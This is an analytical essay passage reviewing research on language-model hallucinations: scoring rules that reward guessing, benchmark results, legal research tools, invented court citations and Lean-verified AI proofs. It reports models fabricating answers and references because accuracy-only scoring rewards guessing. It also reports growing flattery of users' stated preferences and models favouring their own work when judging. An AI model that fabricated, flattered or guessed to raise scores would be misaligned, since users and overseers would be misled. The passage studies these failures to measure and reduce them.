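- With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and answering is worth 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer.
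- With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50 per cent and answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should still answer.
- With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 per cent and answering is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know".

Examiners can create the same incentive without taking points away by giving L/(1 + L) of a point for declining to answer. If L is 3, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, more than the 0.6 points expected from an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

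Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof assumes only that some answer has a chance of being right, so it would apply equally to a person who understood the question perfectly.

They also examined ten tests behind four popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users' messages out of 10. Under the marking instructions, a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4.

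Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but people testing language models have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, a question might include the rule that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should decline if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. No single penalty suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. When the rule is stated, the same model can adjust how readily it guesses to the harm a wrong answer would do.

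### SimpleQA with and without a stated rule

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note saying that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Percentage of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
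|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three and a half times as many false answers. When the stated rule doesn't penalize wrong answers, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

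The two rows for GPT-5-mini matter more for the pessimistic inference. One added instruction raised its false answers from 21 to 77 per cent. Any understanding GPT-5-mini lacks was missing in both runs, so that lack can't explain the difference.

The same rows suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 62 per cent of the questions but gained only 6 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. Without that instruction, 43 per cent of its answers were right. This fits the evidence that models have some internal signal of what they know.

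The main experiment tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four stronger models. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it said "I don't know". The table shows each model's average score without and with this check. A rubric is open if the question includes the penalty and closed if it doesn't.

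| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can calculate the error rates from the first two columns. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Most users would probably welcome that trade-off. But a developer who judged the model by accuracy would see a 7-point loss and might leave the check out.

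With open rubrics, the check improved every score, including plain accuracy. However, the accuracy test used a different version of the check. Because the scoring rule didn't penalize wrong answers, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of letting the check abstain. This is a sensible way to follow the rule, but it raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1. But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The check also had limits, since most of GPT-5's remaining errors were wrong answers it had given twice.

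Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so questions that don't specify this are closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". They ran each model on its default settings, so the table does not compare companies fairly.

The experiment also doesn't test their larger claim, that hallucinations persist because developers are trying to get high accuracy scores. It shows which scores would improve if a developer added a check, but nobody trained models under the two kinds of scoring to compare the results. The claim is plausible, because developers advertise accuracy on such tests, but the evidence for it is indirect.

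### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalizes wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated system that used GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised them, and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. People only reviewed and validated them. The models have no web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

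A second model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and applies a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

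This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all the answers it gave. GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, got 39 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the remaining 61 per cent, or about 49 per cent of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16 per cent right but had a rate of 26 per cent, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions.

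Leaving aside partly right answers, about 44 per cent of GPT-5's answers were right, compared with 42 per cent of Haiku's. An answer from Haiku was therefore no more trustworthy than one from GPT-5, despite the threefold difference in hallucination rates. Haiku gave fewer than half as many false answers as GPT-5 because it answered far fewer questions.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 it did not get right, or 20 per cent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right, still gets 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

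The net score has a different weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point this out, and add that no model did this. Even the most cautious one attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

### The best rates since November 2025

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate, 28 per cent, though it also gives the paper's figure of 26 per cent. The next-best models were at 48 per cent. By mid-September 2026, the leaderboard at Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed much lower rates. A new version followed in October, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the results as of 1 November.

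| | November 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hallucination rate | 28% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Second lowest | 48% | 12% | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Highest net score | 4.8 | 44 | 54 |
| Highest accuracy | 39% | 67% | 68% |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models have a lower net score on it than on the original, so the rise from 44 to 54 probably understates the improvement. The new version should have affected hallucination rates less, because questions that a model answers correctly don't count towards its rate.

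Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, so developers could have trained their models on those. The scores show no sign of this. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, a news report on the new version, Voss (2026) gives Carbon a rate of 4.2 per cent, much lower than the 11 per cent on Artificial Analysis's own page. Voss's figure is close to the 4 per cent listed for Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models, unless an update on 7 November changed the results.

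Voss also calls 4.2 per cent "a meaningful error floor", but a low rate on one version of one test doesn't show that further improvement is impossible. The same reasoning would have put the floor at 28 per cent in November 2025. The fall since then rules out a floor above the rates that models have now reached, but not one at or below them.

### Knowing little and admitting it

MiniCPM5-1B has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its rate of 1 per cent means that it gave a wrong answer to only one of every 100 questions it failed to get right. GPT-5, a far more capable model, gave a wrong answer to 81 of every 100 such questions. This spread shows that a model's readiness to decline is largely separate from how much it knows. If a lack of understanding determined how often a model makes false statements, we would expect the smaller model to do worse.

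This is not yet a counterexample to the linking premise, which covers only systems that answer a useful share of questions. A model with one billion parameters can store few specialist facts. If it answers 3 per cent of such questions correctly and declines nearly all the others, it is little more useful than a program that always outputs "I don't know".

Gemini 4 Carbon is a better test, because it combined a low hallucination rate with the highest net score. Those two figures imply that it got about 59 per cent of all questions right and 5 per cent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and its accuracy and net score imply that it got 22 per cent wrong. These rounded shares let us estimate how each model would score with other penalties for wrong answers.

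| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

The model with the most correct answers gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers might prefer Carbon. Fable might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated a high penalty for wrong answers.

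About 93 per cent of the answers Carbon gave were right, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5 a year earlier on questions that were probably easier. That requires both more knowledge and better judgment about when to answer, so Carbon did not get its low rate simply by refusing. Argon's rate was even lower, at 4 per cent, but it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, because it gave so few wrong answers and its net score was still not among the top three.

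Scores like these now count towards a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the company's overall index of model ability, and the hallucination rate another 5 per cent. A model that declined every question would earn the full 5 per cent for hallucination rate but nothing for accuracy.

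These rates come from difficult questions, so they are weak evidence of how often models are wrong in everyday use. The test prompt also encourages models to admit ignorance, which most users' prompts don't do. Both the rates and the rankings could differ without that encouragement, as GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest.

### Invented references

References are a good test of whether a model declines the right questions, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four large indexes of publications.

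Overall, 55.4 per cent of the responses were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3 per cent. Even when a model named a real paper and included a working identifier, it often gave the correct first author but made up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6 per cent of its responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, but it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined almost nothing and fabricated 13.0 per cent. A reference from Opus 4.8 was therefore more likely to be fabricated than one from Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 lowered its fabrication rate by answering less often, and it doesn't seem to have chosen very well which requests to decline.

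A Stanford University study published in November, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), seems to contradict this. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original studies, from 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these two models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

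The difference probably comes mostly from the task. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite and keep to well-known ones. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fill one particular gap, complete with authors and an identifier. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had been published, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. The models in the Stanford test were also newer. Invented references have therefore become rare when a model can cite works it knows, but they were still common in mid-2026 when the request forced it to go beyond those works.

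That pattern doesn't point to understanding as the cause. The original ChatGPT and its successors all generate references by predicting text, yet on the same prompts the share of invented references fell from more than half to a very small fraction.

### What faded and what grew

Queen and Zou fitted a trend to each finding and classified the finding by how much of its original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called it expired if a fifth or less was left.

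| Result in September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Invented references, miscounted letters, giving up a right answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinations in specialised fields, invented names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 | |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, models favouring their own work when judging |

Researchers tend to publish striking failures, so the findings were not a random sample of models' failures. Publication also gives developers a reason to fix the published ones. The study is therefore better evidence that developers can remove a known weakness than that models have few weaknesses left. A finding can also count as expired even if a few models still show a strong effect.

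Models have become more likely to praise work if the user has said they like it, but much less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it.

One possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that the two kinds of flattery affect scores differently. A model loses a point for giving up a right answer on any test with an answer key, but no answer key penalizes it for praising a mediocre poem, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. This difference in rewards could explain why one habit grew while the other nearly disappeared, which a constant indifference to truth could not.

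### Easy questions, every time

Missing facts explain many of the errors on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. Errors on questions that contain everything needed to answer them would be better evidence for the pessimist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a new test from Google DeepMind, tests for such errors with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in 136 families of four closely related tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

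Most tests report how often a model succeeds in a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also grouped related prompts into families and measured how often a model got every repeated attempt in a family right. The top five models were right in 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, and they solved every family at least once. But the share of families they got right every time ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the highest scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

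The best model still fails about one in thirteen families of easy questions. Rojas concludes that it gets about one in thirteen individual questions wrong, but a model has to answer several questions correctly to pass a family. If each answer has a 98 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent. So the headline score is roughly what one would expect from a model that gets 1 answer in 50 wrong.

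Even that rate is probably higher than the rate on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers left out questions that every model already answered reliably. The first prompt in each family had to produce an error from at least one of five models in May or June 2026, and it had to make the failure look absurd.

Still, counting mugs doesn't require obscure knowledge, and a person who understood the question would rarely get it wrong after looking carefully. This exam therefore supports the linking premise more than the factual tests do. Visual perception also accounts for 73 per cent of the errors, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. A defender of the premise could argue that these models lack some grasp of what a picture shows.

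If so, the missing capacity is functional, and models have it to very different degrees. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families that a model got right every time ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent. The best models also solved every family at least once, so they have much of the ability but apply it inconsistently. Comparing two answers to the same prompt, as in the SimpleQA experiment, would reveal some errors when the answers differ. Detecting an error that a model repeats every time, such as miscounting the same mugs, would require a check from outside the model.

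## Answers checked against outside sources: legal research tools and formal proofs

An outside check can come before or after a language model writes an answer. Companies sell legal research tools in which a program first fetches documents for the model to work from. Mathematicians now use a program that tests long proofs written by AI and discards any that fail. The results have been very different, although language models write the answers in both cases.

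### Four steps, each with its own errors

Retrieval has four steps, and a different mistake can enter at each. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools for American lawyers and found examples of all of them:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search. If the question rests on a mistake, so does the search. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, the LexisNexis tool Lexis+ AI searched for some, although Wilgarten is fictional.
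2. A search program fetches the documents that match best, usually by similarity of wording. For Wilgarten it found a real case, Luther v. Locke, probably because the order repeats the word "judge" and the plaintiff was called William Luther.
3. The model writes an answer from the documents, and may misread them. A Westlaw tool described the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States as the opposite of what the court had decided.
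4. The system adds citations, which may be wrong or missing. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its designers had blocked citations to cases marked as bad law, which would remove the warning but leave the bad rule in the answer.

An answer can state the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support it. For example, it might say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, as the Supreme Court held in Obergefell v. Hodges, but cite Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded". They count both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinated, so their rates cover more than false statements about the law.

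### The legal tools of 2024

The companies had made strong promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard even if it cited Brown v. Board of Education for every question.

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had failed. Some questions came from practice bar exams. Others asked about law that differs between courts or had recently changed, asked for a simple fact such as who wrote an opinion, or contained a false assumption. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave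 no citation for its main claims.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The last column is derived from the others and changes the ranking. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but a lawyer who got a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI had nearly an even chance of being misled. That tool searched only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often could not answer.

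GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But the researchers had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing, so the comparison probably overstates the legal tools' advantage. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the tests. People still quote the figures as current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) gave 17 to 33 per cent as the rate at which such tools hallucinate.

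The misreadings are better evidence for the pessimist than most errors on memory tests. When the tool reported the opposite of the decision in Robers, the text it needed was presumably in the prompt, and a lawyer who had understood that text would not have made that mistake. But such mistakes would support an error floor only if they persisted as models and search tools improved.

### Checking whether a source supports the claim

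*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this, because it reuses 200 of the Stanford team's legal questions. It adds 50 more from old bar exams, as well as questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Every prompt included an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. Another model played the user and generated two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three replies.

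An automated judge then took up to five claims from each reply, found the cited source and read the relevant parts of its full text. It marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. For programming, it marked a whole reply as hallucinated if the code used a package or function that does not exist. The researchers ran two strong models of the time both with and without web search:

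| Percentage hallucinated | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but it helped least with law. GPT-5.2's rate for law rose slightly with search, though this may be due to chance, since the rate without search varied between 25.7 and 33.5 per cent depending only on how long the researchers let the model reason.

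Opus 4.5's 33 per cent and Westlaw's 33 per cent two years earlier can't show a trend in either direction, because the two studies used different measures and different tasks. The Stanford figure for Westlaw is a share of answers, whereas the newer one is a share of claims. If an answer contains five independent claims and each fails 7.7 per cent of the time, about a third of answers will contain at least one failure. By that reckoning, Opus 4.5 did much worse than Westlaw's tool. But it also had a harder job, since it had to support every factual claim and had the open web to search instead of a legal database.

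A model that can search seldom invents a paper, but it often attributes to a real paper something the paper doesn't contain. On research papers, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent and unsupported content from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent.

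Some of this happened because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. However much a reader understands, they can't know what is in a file that won't open, though a careful reader would leave the claim out. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first reply also came up again later, because the model was now working from a conversation that contained them.

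Results are far better on short questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA correctly. About 3 per cent of the answers in that test's answer key are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2 per cent on a test with search and 30.6 per cent on one without, although the two tests asked different questions.

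Hicks and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attempts to connect models to databases had failed. Retrieval had not eliminated false statements then, and still had not for these models in early 2026, but the claim was wrong if it meant that retrieval doesn't help. Their explanation, that a bullshitter would use sources only to sound more convincing, has mixed support. When a model cites a real source that doesn't support its claim, that looks very much like what they had in mind. But search also cut Opus 4.5's unsupported content by almost two thirds, which wouldn't have happened if the model had used sources only to sound convincing.

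### Invented cases in court

The best-documented hallucinations come from lawyers using chatbots without checking the output. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a made-up citation, with a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

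The list has grown quickly. It had 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A later copy of Charlotin's page has 1,352. The software vendor Vaquill put the total at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

This count of decisions can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count roughly tripled in less than ten months, but that could have happened even if each AI-assisted filing had become half as likely to contain an invented case, as long as there were six times as many of those filings. The count would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers checked more citations, and it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

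Each entry also depended on someone filing the document without looking the case up. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that this keeps happening despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. UNC Law Library mentions court rules that require filings to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A program can confirm that a case exists by searching a database, but someone or something has to read the case to find out whether a filing cites it accurately.

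### How a small program checks a proof

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning as well as the references. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, or more than a quadrillion for 50 variables.

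The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that no method could do fundamentally better. Formally, there is some constant c greater than 0 for which every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had proved this false in October. For a puzzle with n variables and m conditions, its algorithm takes

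(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it drops below cn, however small c is. OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, which was enough to refute the hypothesis.

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its centre, the kernel, checks every finished proof. Suppose we define a number n as odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one must supply k. If the proof offers k = 2, Lean works out that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5 and rejects it. If it offers k = 1, Lean accepts it. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, one needs a new k for each old one:

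(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

The new k is 2k² + 2k, and Lean uses rules of algebra it has already checked to confirm that the two sides are equal. The proof about 3-SAT is a very long chain of such steps, and Lean's kernel would reject it if any step were invalid.

This procedure works the same way whether a person, a language model or a program that guesses at random proposes the steps. If a model gets 99 per cent of its proofs wrong, then out of 1,000 attempts the kernel rejects 990 and the user receives ten correct proofs. A better model would deliver more proofs, but they would be no more reliable. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and programmers have written several independent ones, so a fault in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others.

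The kernel understands nothing, and Searle could carry out its checks by hand in his Chinese room. If the model that wrote the proof doesn't understand it either, the whole system lacks understanding, but it still doesn't certify invalid proofs. The system is also useful enough for the linking premise to apply, since it settled a question that experts had worked on for decades.

Nor can a pessimist dismiss it as another pocket calculator, because only the checking follows a fixed procedure, not the search for a proof.

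People could rely on the argument before they understood all of it. Anthropic published a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model, that also has a Lean proof. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Researchers soon posted simpler versions to make the idea clear. A month after the announcements, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

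### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. If someone mistyped the definition of "odd" as n = 2k, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check the formal statement of a machine-checked proof.

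Stefan Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, for the weaker bound. He also worked out how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything except try every possibility. Even the faster version needs at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer's memory could hold. The theorem is true, but it does not make such puzzles easy to solve in practice.

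Sometimes the formal statement is weaker than people expect. A mathematician quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recalls a message from the company Logical Intelligence in May 2026. Its system had formalized in Lean an entire AI-written paper that gave a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. When he and a colleague read the code, they found that it proved the counterexample only on the assumption that a certain deep theorem of number theory holds, and Lean had not checked that theorem.

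A formal proof can also rest on openly declared assumptions. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* presents a "machine-verified" proof that P is not equal to NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. The proof has no gaps that Lean would flag, but it relies on two axioms, which are statements Mintpath declares and Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath describes both as classical results with published proofs. Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as Mintpath wrote them, and P versus NP remains open.

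Publicity can also go beyond what a correct proof shows. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the company published a narrower result than it had announced. Lean checks only theorems, so it can't detect a mismatch between a proof and its announcement.

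### Why a court case is harder to check than a proof

One could try to build a legal equivalent of the kernel, a program that accepts a citation only if the words it relies on appear in the source. It would accept several of the errors in the Stanford study. Westlaw's tool stated that the court in Bragg v. Linden Research had recognised certain property rights of video game players. The court's opinion contains nearly the same words, but the court was using them to describe what the defendant had announced. In another test, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion cases from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, relying on a real case that described it, but the Supreme Court had since overruled Casey.

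A legal opinion mixes the court's decision with the parties' arguments and older law that the court may reject. A later case can also change the opinion's authority while its text stays the same. In Lean, each term has the definition given in the file, and proving a new theorem doesn't invalidate an earlier one.

This is why even careful people disagree about documents. When a fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the answers in the Stanford study, the new grades matched the originals 85.4 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims about research papers, and the two agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5 per cent of the time.

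A checker that makes mistakes still helps, but how many unsupported claims remain depends on how often the model makes them. Suppose a checker misjudges 12 per cent of both supported and unsupported claims, and 30 per cent of a model's claims are unsupported. Out of 100 claims, the checker lets through 3.6 unsupported and 61.6 supported ones, so about 5.5 per cent of the claims the reader sees are unsupported. If 60 per cent of the model's claims were unsupported, the figure would be about 17 per cent. With Lean, a worse model gets fewer proofs accepted, but no more false ones.

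In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results above fit that description. Programming falls somewhere in between. *HalluHard* counted code that called functions that don't exist. Running the code would expose most of those errors immediately, but a summary of a medical guideline can't be tested that way.

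As with the calculator and the chatbot, a lack of understanding can't explain this gap by itself, because both kinds of system use language models. A pessimist can reply that understanding matters precisely where no mechanical check exists, because it is then the only safeguard left.

### Has the need for understanding only moved?

That reply leads to a more general objection that checking only shifts the need for understanding to the checker or the user.

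For proofs, the understanding hasn't passed to the checker, since the kernel works by rules alone. People still need some understanding to decide whether the formal statement is the one they care about, but this is much less work than understanding the proof. Szeider's note confirms the Lean statement and expressly leaves aside whether the proof in OpenAI's paper is correct. People would have to do the same work when consulting a human expert, because they have to know whether the answer addresses their question. Even someone who understands mathematics perfectly well can mistype a definition.

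The objection is stronger for documents. Magesh and colleagues decided that automated grading was unsuitable for legal work and read everything themselves. They warn lawyers to open each cited case, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Longer answers take longer to check, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Checking may take up much of the time a tool saves on research.

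But a language model can now do part of this reading. The judge in *HalluHard* was GPT-5-mini with a search tool. When checking whether a source supported a claim, it agreed with the two postgraduates' joint verdict 87.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (92.5 per cent). The sample was small and covered only research papers, so the judge may do worse on legal opinions. A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. But if checking a source required genuine understanding, a model without it should have done far worse.

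The user's understanding is not a reliable safeguard either. The lawyers in Charlotin's database knew what citations were for and could have checked each case in minutes.
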